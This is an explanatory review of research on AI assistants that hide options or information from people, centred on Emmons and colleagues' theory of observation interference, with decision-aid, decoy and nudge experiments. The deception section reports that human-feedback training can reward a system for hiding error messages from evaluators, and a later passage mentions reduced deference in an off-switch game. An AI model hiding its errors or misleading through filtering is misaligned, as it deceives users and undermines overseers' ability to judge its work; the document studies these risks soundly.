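Experiments with decision aids support the basic case for leaving out options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a wildfire on a ten-by-ten map, picking one burning tile to put out at each step. An AI system rated the burning tiles and let the player choose only the highest-rated tile or others rated within a set margin of it. A margin of 1 allowed every burning tile, and a margin near 0 allowed practically only the highest-rated one.

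Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Their average reward was about 30% higher than that of players with a free choice, and 2.3% higher than that of the AI system playing alone. Leaving people some choice therefore improved the result, even though the system alone did far better than people alone. This fits the table above, where the best menu is often longer than one item and shorter than the full list.

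*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports similar findings for labelling images. People were more likely to find the right label when they had fewer candidates to choose from, and when they had to choose from the set rather than being free to ignore it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains why requiring people to choose from the set helped. When people could go outside the set, they sometimes supplied a correct label that was missing from it, but more often they chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one.

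These averages can hide losses to individuals. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) points out that someone who would have been right alone may fail because the system left out the correct label. Using people's answers from two studies, it finds a trade-off between average accuracy and how often this happens. In the two-item example with β = 1 and p = 0.8, removing B raises the average chance of choosing the item one wants from 0.731 to 0.8, but lowers it from 0.731 to 0 for a person who wants B.

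Everyone had the same goal in all these tasks, and the system was uncertain only about how to reach it. The experiments show that noisy choosers can gain from shorter menus, but not that a recommender can tell which film somebody wants well enough to hide the others.

### Decoys and near-copies in real choices

Under Boltzmann choice, adding a poor item to a menu reduces every other item's share by the same proportion. People don't always choose this way. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which one group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. A second group could also choose a plain pen. Only 2% took it, but the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. Under Boltzmann choice, that share would have fallen to about 35%.

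Psychologists call this the attraction effect. The plain pen is a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one alternative (the nice pen) but not clearly worse than the others (the money). The effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this case it also violates a weaker principle, regularity, under which adding an option never raises the share of choices that go to an existing one.

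How large and reliable the effect is remains in dispute:

- *Where are the context effects?* combines 23 papers with 29,538 observations. Decoys reliably changed the target's share relative to its competitor, but had only a weak effect on the target's absolute share.
- *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, another meta-analysis, finds that decoys violated independence throughout, but regularity only when they resembled the higher-quality brand.
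- *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which only 11 reliably succeeded. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made it much smaller.
- In an experiment with 38 people, *Attraction to similar options* finds that they chose the target 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%, and a few people reliably preferred the competitor.

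Film menus are mostly pictures and descriptions, so an assistant shouldn't count on decoys to improve choices. Even a reliable decoy would push viewers towards the same film whatever their mood, which helps only if the assistant has guessed the mood correctly.

The experiment with the pens supports one part of the calculation about terrible alternatives, since hardly anyone took the obviously inferior pen. The rest depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose a person picks the better of two items, worth 1 and 0, 73.1% of the time because they sometimes click without looking, so their error rate stays the same however bad the other item is. Replacing the item worth 0 with one worth −3 then lowers the expected value from 0.731 to −0.08, whereas the formula predicts a rise to 0.928. An assistant that filled menus with terrible alternatives would be exploiting the exponential in the formula,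 and inattentive people would sometimes end up with those alternatives.

The gain from near-copies is even more clearly an artefact, and it has the same cause as the extra bus journeys in the red-bus example. *LESS is More* (2020) shows that similar options also distort predictions of which path a person will take, and proposes a corrected model that limits their influence. With the nested formula from the previous section and r = 0.2, the expected value of the three near-copies falls from 0.891 to 0.772, close to the 0.731 for a single copy.

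Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. *Where are the context effects?* also finds a robust similarity effect, in which a new option takes more of its share from the option it resembles than from the others. Near-copies could still influence a real viewer through their position, by filling the top of the screen and pushing the alternative out of sight.

### Order on the screen

The basic Boltzmann formula does not include position, so moving an item from the top of the list to the bottom does not change its predicted chance of being chosen. In practice, order affects what people look at. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reviews several field studies. On Amazon, consumers never left the first page of results in 72.1% of searches. The travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, and Ursu found that rank affected which hotels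 they examined but not which of the examined hotels they booked. Fong and colleagues found that position matters partly because looking further takes effort and partly because people expect the best items to come first.

Schleef's own experiment tests what happens when the ranking also serves the platform's interests. Participants first stated how they valued a risky gamble, which gave an estimate of their attitude to risk. They then chose repeatedly from lists of ten lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. One algorithm selected and ordered the lotteries by their estimated utility to the participant. The other also considered each lottery's cost to the platform, so it favoured lotteries that the participant would like but that paid little on average. Each participant made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order, and knew only that "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm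 2" were different. The final sample was 284 people in the United States, who took part in July 2024.

Participants chose the top-ranked lottery more often than any other under both algorithms. They picked it 44.6% of the time when the ranking was designed to benefit them and 21.3% of the time when it was also designed to benefit the platform. Under the second algorithm, the expected payout of the lotteries they chose was about $0.70 lower. Adjusted for their attitude to risk, the loss was equivalent to about $0.57 per round, on lotteries that typically paid about $6.

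The drop from 44.6% to 21.3% shows that participants did more than take whatever came first. Someone who blindly takes the top option half the time would have chosen it at least half the time under either algorithm. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of order, because the two algorithms also selected different lotteries from the same set of twenty, and no group saw a random order. Some of the loss may have occurred because good lotteries were left off the list.

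The helpful ranking always put the lottery with the highest estimated utility first, yet participants chose a different one more than half the time. We can't tell from the choices alone whether these were mistakes or whether the estimates, which relied on a single question about risk, gave a poor picture of what people wanted. A one-item menu would have prevented the mistakes if the estimates were right, but it would have done harm if they were poor, because many of the departures would then have been sensible.

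Schleef models the effect of position by adding a term for rank, much like the bias λ in the previous section, to the utility of each lottery. In such a model, putting the best item first is optimal for the person. Ordering the items helpfully also has an advantage over shortening the menu when the assistant is unsure of θ, because a viewer who wants the second film can still pick it.

### Whether choice has a value of its own

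The case for a one-item menu assumes that the reward depends only on which item the person ends up with. Many people would object that choosing for oneself matters too, and *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and were asked to rescue it from ten critical situations. The software showed six actions each time and let participants choose from one, two, four or all six of them. The correct action was always available, except in the last situation, which nobody could resolve.

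People with one selectable action made the most accurate decisions, since that action was the right one. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload than people with four or six actions. But they felt less autonomous than everyone else, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. Both differences grew over the session. Two selectable actions were enough to avoid most of the drop in autonomy. The number of actions had no clear effect on how motivated people felt. Ten rounds of an online task are weak evidence about months of using a film service.

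One reply is to include the value of choosing in the reward. If having a choice is worth 0.1 in the two-item example, the threshold for removing B at β = 1 rises from 73.1% to 83.1%. But it is hard to decide what counts as a choice. An assistant that gets 0.1 for any two-item menu will show the best item beside one worth −3, because that menu earns 1.028 and the best item alone earns 1. The bonus has to depend on whether the person could reasonably want either item.

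Another reply is that the model already accounts for the practical value of choice. An assistant unsure of θ keeps B on the menu because the person knows something it doesn't, and the same reasoning is used to argue for letting a person switch an AI system off. But this doesn't protect the choices of someone whose preferences the assistant can predict almost perfectly.

Some objections to short menus don't concern welfare. Manski and Sheshinski quote John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling them. Adding a bonus to the reward function doesn't answer Mill's objection, because he rejects the planner's whole calculation. A defender of short menus can reply that a recommender compels nobody, since viewers can search elsewhere or use a different service.

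That reply is weaker if people can't tell a good recommender from a bad one. Schleef let participants pay to change the odds of getting either algorithm for a final ten rounds. They paid $0.14 on average to favour the one that served them, but the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. A button that reveals the hidden options would give people a more direct remedy, because they could use it without judging the recommender as a whole. It would let a viewer reach a film that the assistant wrongly left out, though the image-labelling results suggest that it would also lead to some additional mistakes.

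## Why a helpful assistant may filter what a rational person sees

In the examples so far, the assistant left options off the menu because the person might pick a worse one by mistake. That reason doesn't apply to someone who always picks the best option they can identify. But Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the same goal as this person must sometimes hide information from them, because hiding it is the assistant's only way to communicate something it knows. Human error and the need to learn what the person wants can also lead an assistant to hide things, but this argument relies on neither.

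### Less informative signals

The argument requires a precise definition of when one signal is less informative than another. Emmons and colleagues use a test that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. Signal B is at most as informative as signal A if someone who sees only A could produce B from it, randomizing if necessary, without knowing the state of the world. Formally, there must be a random function F that, when applied to A in any state s, gives each possible value of B with the probability it has in s. F must be the same in every state because the person applying it doesn't know the true state. Economists call B a garbling of A. A is strictly more informative if B can be produced from A in this way but A can't be produced from B.

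For example, a viewer can round a film's average rating of 3.7 to four stars, but can't recover the 3.7 from the four stars. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. A viewer can't work out a film's running time from its age rating, or vice versa.

A theorem Blackwell proved in 1951 implies that B is a garbling of A exactly when a person who maximises expected reward does at least as well with A as with B in every possible decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof. One direction is easy to see. If B is a garbling of A, a person with A can always turn it into B and then do whatever they would have done with B.

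An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a strictly more informative signal. Requiring equal effects excludes cases in which the assistant can't give the person more information without changing the results. For example, if the assistant closes a window to keep a room warm, the person can no longer hear the street, but this isn't interference, because leaving the window open would have changed the temperature.

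### The software example

A person wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, and asks the computer for a list of versions. Each of the ten versions may or may not be available, and may or may not be compatible with the other software on the machine. The person can see only which versions are available, and the assistant can see only which are compatible. Installing a version that is both available and compatible gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. At least one version is always both, and all combinations that meet this condition are equally likely.

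The assistant's only move is to hide versions from the list before the person sees it. In the formal game, the person can still install a hidden version by entering its number. The short menus in the previous section, by contrast, limited what the person could choose.

The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. One shows the full list, and the other 1,023 are interference. Someone looking at the full list could cover versions 3 and 7 with a hand, so a list without those two versions is a garbling of the full one.

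If the assistant hides nothing, the person has to guess among the available versions. If only one is available, it is certain to be compatible. With two available, the chance of picking a compatible one is 2/3, and with all ten it is just over 1/2. Across all 4¹⁰ − 3¹⁰ = 989,527 equally likely combinations, the person succeeds in 523,776, or 52.9%. If the assistant instead hides exactly the incompatible versions, everything left on the list is both available and compatible, so the person always succeeds. Neither player knew beforehand which versions would work, but the filtered list combines what they each know.

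Every optimal policy pair in this game earns 1 every time, since the filter makes this possible. An assistant that always shows the full list can't achieve this, so in every optimal pair the assistant sometimes hides versions. The person benefits from the filter without needing a code, because they pick any version on the list, just as they would if it were unfiltered. This is Proposition 4.4 in the paper, which states that in some games every optimal pair has an assistant that interferes and a person who takes what they see at face value.

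### Why more information seems to hurt

For a single decision-maker, extra information never lowers the expected reward of the best policy, because the person can ignore it. With several players, it can. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions games with a first-mover advantage, where the second player does worse because they see the first player's move. In a game of chicken, for instance, a driver who sees that the other has locked the steering wheel has to swerve.

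That explanation doesn't apply here, because the person and the assistant have no conflict of interest. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits every player, and Emmons and colleagues note that this class includes games with a shared reward. However, the earlier results cover games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. In the software example, the assistant's move determines what the person sees, so the move itself can carry information.

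Emmons and colleagues resolve the puzzle by comparing policies instead of single actions. The following table shows what happens to each kind of version under the two policies:

| The version is | Full list | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|
| available and compatible | on the list | on the list |
| available but incompatible | on the list | missing |
| compatible but unavailable | missing | missing |
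| neither | missing | missing |

Once the person knows the rule behind the filtered list, neither list is a garbling of the other. They can't produce the filtered list from the full one because they don't know which lines to remove, and the filtered list isn't enough to restore the full one, since a missing version may be unavailable or merely incompatible. Losing that distinction doesn't matter for this choice, because the person only needs to know which available versions are compatible, and the filtered list shows exactly those.

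In this second sense, a policy interferes with observations if at some step the assistant could have followed another rule that had the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward but gave a strictly more informative signal to a person who knew the rule. The software filter interferes at the level of actions but not policies.

The policy-level definition can also count inaction as interference. Suppose an assistant knows that a door is locked and leaves it alone. Trying the handle in front of the person would change nothing in the world, but it would show them that the door is locked, so not trying it is interference at the policy level.

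In a weather example, a display shows a random number between −20 and 0 if it is cold outside and between 0 and 40 if it is warm. The assistant has other hints about the temperature and can overwrite the number. Writing "12" whatever the weather would erase the original signal, so each overwriting action, considered by itself, is interference. But if the assistant always writes its best estimate in degrees and the person knows this, the person may learn far more from the display than before.

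### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.2 covers games where the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person can work out from their own observations everything the assistant has observed. In any such game, there is at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action and the person takes observations at face value.

The proof uses the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem. It starts with an optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomises, and replaces each interfering action with its more informative equivalent. The person can then apply the function F to the better signal and act only on the result, as they would have under interference. The world develops in the same way, so the reward is the same. The person knows when to do this because they know what the assistant has seen and hence what it would have hidden.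 If F involves chance, the person would also have to remember earlier random draws, which policies in this model don't allow. A lemma shows that the person can get the same results without this memory by inferring the probabilities of the earlier draws from what they have observed and done.

The argument breaks down in the software example because the person with the full list doesn't know which versions the assistant would have hidden.

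In another example from the paper, an assistant without private information chooses to reveal errors. It tries to install CUDA on a remote machine that keeps no log unless the assistant switches logging on first. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person declines and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this will sometimes expose its own failure.

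By Theorem 4.7, every assistance game has an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level, even without the condition about private information. The proof again replaces a policy with a more informative one and lets the person garble the result. But there may be infinitely many policies, so the search for a more informative one might never end. The proof avoids this by choosing, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the world, measured by entropy. Such a policy exists because the set of optimal policies includes its own limits and entropy varies continuously over it. No policy can be strictly more informative than this one, because it would also belong to an optimal pair and would lower the entropy further.

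This theorem does not rule out other optimal pairs in which the assistant needlessly hides information. If a piece of information makes no difference to the person's choice, showing it and hiding it earn the same reward, so an algorithm that optimizes only reward may return either policy. A designer who wants the more informative policy has to specify that separately.

### Telling the person instead

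The software assistant hides versions only because it can't send the person messages. Theorem 4.5 shows that if the assistant has a free channel with enough capacity to send everything it observes, there is always an optimal policy pair in which it takes no interfering action and the person takes observations at face value. In the proof, the assistant reports everything it has seen at every step, so it has no private information, and the rest follows the proof of Theorem 4.2. In the software example, the assistant shows the full list and says which versions are compatible, and the person picks a version that is both listed and compatible.

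Hiding is often a poor substitute for such a channel. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with a game about five products, each with two scores drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The person sees one score, the assistant may see the other, and a product is worth the sum of the two. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those whose scores it expects to be lowest. The paper reports simulations with a noisy chooser. For a person who always picks the visible product with the highest score, exact calculation gives these expected rewards:

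| Products hidden | Assistant sees no scores | Assistant sees all five of its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.333 |

An assistant that sees no scores only does harm by hiding products, as Theorem 4.2 would suggest. One that sees all its scores should hide two or three. If it hides four, it makes the choice using only its own information, and the result is no better than if the person chose unaided. In the simulations too, the more private information the assistant has, the more products it should hide. If the two players could pool their scores, the expected reward would be 1.477, so the best of these filters achieves a little under 60% of the gain that pooling could bring.

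Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice even for assistants that can send text, because messages take time and effort to read and the person may not understand them well enough to act on them.

The effort of reading a message matters more in some games than in others. In the software example, the filter already achieves the maximum result, so a message that takes any effort to read leaves the person worse off than the filter does. In the product game, pooling the scores adds about 0.06 to the best result in the table, so a message would be worthwhile if the effort of reading it reduced the result by less than that. A well-designed display can reduce the effort. If the software list greyed out incompatible versions instead of removing them, the person would see both facts about each version at a glance.

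Communication also makes an optimal pair of policies easier to compute, because players who share all their private information in effect act as a single decision-maker. More communication never lowers the best achievable shared reward, but Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that adding a limited channel can make an AI system defer to the person less.

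### What the person must know about the filter

A person's beliefs are calibrated if the things they consider 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. According to Proposition 2.2, a person who knows the game and the assistant's fixed policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant interferes. The person treats the assistant as part of the environment, like a measuring instrument with known biases, and applies Bayes' rule. Interference can still leave them more uncertain.

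In the software example, suppose version 4 is missing from the filtered list. It is equally likely to be available but incompatible, compatible but unavailable, or neither. A person who knows how the list is filtered concludes that there is a 1/3 chance that version 4 is available, while a person who assumes the list shows every available version concludes that it is certainly unavailable.

Both people install a working version, so the mistaken belief is harmless within the game, though it might not be outside it. If a colleague needs version 4 for another machine, the second person will say it isn't available. The assistant's reward covers only the consequences the designer included, so the assistant may have no incentive to prevent false beliefs that matter outside the game.

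Proposition 2.3 extends the result to an assistant that changes its policy each time the game repeats. The person must then know the initial policy and the rule for updating it. Emmons and colleagues add that a calibrated probability distribution over possible policies is enough. Someone who is unsure whether a list is filtered can learn about this from experience, but someone who starts out certain that it isn't will remain certain if they update by Bayes' rule.

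These conditions are easier to meet for a rule such as "hide incompatible versions" than for a commercial feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, report that Facebook used close to 100,000 factors to choose stories for its News Feed. They interviewed 40 users around Champaign, Illinois, and 62.5% didn't know that the feed hid anything. Those users blamed missing stories on their own fast scrolling or rare visits. Participants also often believed that friends had chosen to exclude them, a false inference like the one about version 4.

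Most of the participants who knew about the filter had noticed that some friends appeared in their feed much more than others. In the theory's terms, they had inferred something about the policy from their observations. When the researchers showed participants what the feed had left out, many who hadn't known about the filter were surprised and angry at first, but by the end most were satisfied with what they saw. Two to six months later, most people were about as satisfied as before the study, but participants used Facebook more actively and felt more in control of it. The study is small and more than a decade old, so its 62.5% figure is weak evidence of how many people are unaware of filtering today.

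People who know that a filter exists don't always allow for it. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), participants formed beliefs from information that had passed through a selection process. Some fully corrected for the selection, but many stated exactly the beliefs they would have held if the missing information had not existed. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they received repeated feedback. Feeds seldom give such feedback, since viewers who never learn what was hidden can't check their guesses about it.

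Search summaries raise the same problem. Emmons and colleagues point out that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web and return only a summary. Suppose an assistant leaves out pages it rates as unreliable. If readers know this, they can treat a missing opposing view as weak evidence that the assistant found no reliable source for it. Otherwise, they may conclude that nobody disagrees. A language model's filtering policy would also be hard for users to learn, because it isn't written down as a rule and can change whenever the developer updates the model.

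Stating the rule would help even when listing every hidden item would take too long. The note "four incompatible versions hidden" gives the person what Proposition 2.2 requires and takes a second to read. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. An override would also provide the missing feedback, because users could compare the filtered list with the full one.

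### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Their definitions compare signals without referring to the person's beliefs or the assistant's goals, so an assistant can interfere without deceiving anyone. This happens in the software example when the person knows about the filter.

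The assistant can also deceive a person without interfering. Suppose the software assistant shows the full list and also sends a message that says the incompatible versions are compatible and the compatible ones are not. A person who knows the message is reversed can learn as much from it as from an honest one, so this is not interference under either definition. But a person who trusts the message will pick an incompatible version whenever one is available. The lie works only if the person is wrong about the assistant's policy, and neither definition covers such mistakes.

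A more useful test for deception may be whether the assistant's policy would still work if the person knew about it. The software filter passes this test because the person does equally well whether or not they know about it, whereas the false message would not work if they knew.

Hiding errors from a human evaluator also fails. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, covers the same results on interference and examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce deceptive behaviour when people see only part of what a system does. Emmons and colleagues cite earlier work by Lang and colleagues showing that such training can reward a system for hiding error messages, because evaluators rate it higher when they don't see the errors. The assistant in the logging example has the opposite incentive because its reward depends on whether the experiment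 works, and the person can decide well only if they know the installation failed.

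## When showing less detail helps a person who makes mistakes

The software filter works because the assistant knows something the person doesn't. Emmons and colleagues describe another game in which the assistant has no private information but still does best by telling the person less, only because the person makes mistakes.

### The manual and the summary

A person about to run a command has to choose between two flags, which are settings typed after the command's name. The worse flag is always worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7. Either flag may be the better one, which gives four possible situations, all equally likely. The assistant can open either the manual, which lists the exact value of each flag, or the summary, which shows only which flag is better.

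Neither page changes what the flags do. A reader of the manual could produce the summary by leaving out the numbers, so opening the summary counts as observation interference. The assistant sees only what the person sees, so it doesn't know the values either when it picks a page.

Someone who never made mistakes would earn 4 on average with either page. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 does slightly worse. After reading the manual, they choose between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half, which gives

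½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.862.

After reading the summary, they know which flag is better and expect it to be worth 4, so they earn

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928.

The assistant should therefore open the summary. Opening neither page would be much worse, because both flags would then have an expected value of 2, so the person would earn 2 whatever their β.

On the expected-loss curve, a person with the manual loses 0.006 on average when the gap is 7 and 0.269 when it is 1. Nearly all of this loss occurs when the gap is 1, because someone who knows that little is at stake picks the worse flag 26.9% of the time. With the summary, they pick it only 1.8% of the time, whatever the true gap. The summary does a little worse than the manual when the gap is 7 but much better when it is 1, so the average loss falls from 0.138 to 0.072.

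A gap of 1 is close to 1.28, the gap at which this person's expected loss from mistakes is largest. If the smaller gap were close to zero, mistakes would hardly matter and the manual would be better. With β = 1 and an average gap of 4, the manual is better when the smaller gap is below about 0.34. The summary is better only when the manual would sometimes reveal a gap small enough to cause errors but large enough for those errors to matter.

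Proposition 6.3 generalises the example. For every β > 0, there is a game in which neither side has private information, yet the best assistant for a Boltzmann chooser with that β must interfere at both the action level and the policy level. The proof uses the flags again and divides every reward by β to keep the choice probabilities the same. For a person with β = 0.1, the better flag would have to be worth 10 or 70.

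When both players play optimally, interference at the policy level is never necessary, because the person can ignore part of the more informative signal. A Boltzmann chooser can't do this, because once they know the gap is 1, they choose less carefully than they would if they thought it was 4, even though choosing more carefully would earn them more.

### Why less reliable people need more detail

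One might expect the simple page to suit the most error-prone people best. In the flag example the opposite is true, as these expected rewards show:

| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.601 | 2.395 |
| 0.25 | 3.263 | 2.924 |
| 0.5 | 3.709 | 3.523 |
| 0.77 | 3.826 | 3.824 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| 1.5 | 3.909 | 3.990 |
| 3 | 3.976 | 4.000 |

The two pages are equally good at a β of about 0.77, and the manual is better below that. Someone who chooses almost at random picks the better flag only slightly more than half the time. The manual makes them a little more likely to pick it when it is worth 7, which is when the right choice matters most.

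The expected-loss curve gives the same answer, since a person does better facing different gaps than facing their average only where β times the gap is below about 2.4. That product is below 2.4 for all three gaps (1, 4 and 7) at β = 0.25, and above it for all three at β = 3. For values of β in between, where some gaps fall on each side of the threshold, the result has to be calculated.

Emmons and colleagues prove two general results about a single decision with any number of options. A signal changes the expected value of each option, and the new values must average out to the values the person would have used without it. In the flag example, the person already knows which flag is better, and the signal is how much better it is.

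By Proposition E.1, if β is positive but small enough, the person does at least as well with the signal as without it in any such decision. At β = 0, the person picks at random, so the signal makes no difference. As β rises from 0, the expected reward initially grows at a rate equal to the variance of the options' values, which is their average squared distance from their mean. For two options with a gap of Δ, the variance is Δ²/4. The average rate is therefore (49/4 + 1/4)/2 = 6.25 with the manual, compared with 16/4 = 4 with the summary. The manual's rate is never lower than the summary's, because averaging the values before taking the variance never increases it.

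Proposition E.2 covers large β and adds the condition that the same option is strictly best under every signal. The signal can then change how much better that option looks, but not which option the person should take. Once β is large enough, the person does at least as well without the signal, and strictly better if the signal ever changes the gaps between options. (The printed statement has the inequality reversed, but its proof and the surrounding text support this version.) When β is large, nearly all the loss comes from the signal that leaves the smallest gap. In the flag example, the chance of an error shrinks roughly like e^(−β) when the person sees a gap of 1, and like e^(−4β) when they expect a gap of 4.

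The extra condition matters because a reliable person gains a lot from learning which option is best. When β is large, showing the summary instead of no page raises the expected reward from 2 to almost 4.

Propositions 6.3 and E.1 are compatible because they fix different quantities. Proposition 6.3 fixes β, which can take any value, and interference can then be optimal in a game with large enough rewards. Proposition E.1 fixes the rewards, and detail then helps when β is small enough.

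The table also suggests that an assistant that doesn't know how reliable the person is (β) has more to lose by withholding the numbers than by showing them. The summary's advantage is never more than about 0.086, near β = 1.3, but the manual's advantage reaches about 0.34, near β = 0.26. If β is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1, the manual earns 3.563 on average and the summary 3.426.

### Hiding products from an unreliable person

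In the game with five products, where the person sees one score for each product and the assistant may see the other, hiding products helps most when the person is least reliable. The person makes a Boltzmann choice, with parameter β, among the visible products, based on the scores they can see. Emmons and colleagues simulated this game with 30,000 trials to calculate the expected reward in each setting. They varied β from 0.01 to 100, the number of scores the assistant sees from zero to five, and the number of products it hides from zero to four.

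For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest expected scores on its side, because it does not see or change the person's own scores (Proposition 7.2).

In one experiment, the assistant sees two of its five scores. At β = 0.01, it does best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the person, even though the person has more information. At higher values of β, hiding too many products wastes what the person knows. Exact calculation gives these expected rewards for the two extremes:

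| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the highest visible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

Hiding four products remains the best policy up to a β of about 2.3. At the other extreme, the assistant should hide only one.

Even an unreliable chooser gives the assistant no reason to hide products unless it has some idea which ones are poor.

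Low β has opposite effects in the two games because the assistant removes products in one and numbers in the other. The person can't choose a hidden product, so hiding poor products raises the average value of what is left, and someone who picks at random receives that average. The summary leaves both flags available. Someone who picks a flag at random earns 2 with either page, so withholding the numbers can't protect them. It only removes their reason to be more careful when the stakes are high.

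"Interference" covers both cases, but they call for different treatment. If an assistant thinks someone is choosing almost at random, the model supports giving them fewer options (provided the assistant knows which are poor) and more detail about the rest.

### Experiments on which details to show

Emmons and colleagues did not test any of this on people but list such tests as future work. The closest evidence comes from research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available.

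*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) models a person who makes mistakes because finding things out takes effort. The person starts with rough beliefs about the options and can improve them through a series of mental steps, each of which takes effort. At each point, they take the step that would be most useful if they had to decide immediately afterwards. They then choose whichever option looks best, with no random error in the choice.

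A nudge in this model reduces the effort that some of the steps take. The designer can remove effort up to a fixed total, but can't add effort to any step or reduce a step's effort below zero. A computer search then looks for the best way to distribute the reductions. Callaway and colleagues chose to maximise the value of the person's decision minus the effort of reaching it. The same method could maximise the chance that the person takes an option the designer picked in advance, by making it easy to discover that option's strengths and its rivals' weaknesses.

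The method was tested in a game with six gambles. Each gamble had three possible payoffs, and the colour of a randomly drawn ball determined which one the participant received. Some of the payoffs were hidden. Uncovering one took one or more clicks, and participants lost a point for each click. They made better decisions with less effort when the method chose which payoffs would take fewer clicks to uncover.

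*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports the human results from a later set of experiments with a similar game. Participants chose among baskets containing different prizes. A table showed how many points each kind of prize was worth but hid how many of each prize a basket held. Participants could pay to uncover individual cells before choosing. Choosing at random earned 150 points, and the best strategy earned about 184 after subtracting the price of uncovering cells.

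In the experiment closest to this question, every game started with six cells uncovered. Three were always chosen at random. Participants earned an average of 163 points after costs when the other three were also random, 170 when they were the cells with the most extreme values, and 175 when a model of human search chose them. Since every game started with the same number of uncovered cells, the gain came from choosing which ones to show.

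Another experiment offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes regardless of what they were worth. Participants chose this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it, and their average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) estimates the 95% confidence intervals for these averages as 155 to 167 and 169 to 181, which do not overlap.

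The default resembles the summary of the two flags because it points to a promising option without giving the numbers behind it. But participants who declined it could uncover cells as usual, so the default didn't withhold anything. Since the earnings are net of costs, some of the increase may have come from participants buying less information rather than choosing better.

In a third experiment, the game suggested a random basket and revealed one of its larger quantities for free. Participants took the suggestion 35% of the time when it came before their own choice and 25% when it came afterwards. Their earnings barely changed, at 171 points without a suggestion, 171 with an early one and 174 with a late one.

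A fourth experiment deducted 1 point instead of 3 for uncovering each cell in one randomly chosen prize's row. When that prize was the most valuable, 94% of participants' first clicks went to its row, compared with 57% when it wasn't. Average earnings rose from 168 to 175 points, but part of this increase came from deducting fewer points for the same clicks.

These experiments support the idea that an assistant can help by deciding which details come first. They don't show that people choose better when they can't get the rest, because none of them compared a full table with a partial one that required the same effort from the reader. The designers also used what they knew about the hidden values, both in the gamble game and when they uncovered the extreme cells. Some of the benefit may therefore come from passing on private information, which plays no part in the flag example.

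Letting a language model make the choice does not avoid the problem. In the 2025 paper, eight models played the basket game and were much more susceptible to nudges than people. In the 2026 version, which tested fourteen models, only some of the stronger reasoning models came close to human levels of susceptibility.

### Reading effort and small stakes

Emmons and colleagues say that the manual is easier to misinterpret because it is more complicated than the summary, but their calculation doesn't include the length of either page and uses the same β for both. In their model, a single line saying "flag 1 is worth 1 and flag 2 is worth 0" would therefore do as much harm as a fifty-page manual. The model predicts that a person will run flag 2 in 26.9% of cases after reading that line, but in 1.8% of cases if the line says "flag 1 is better".

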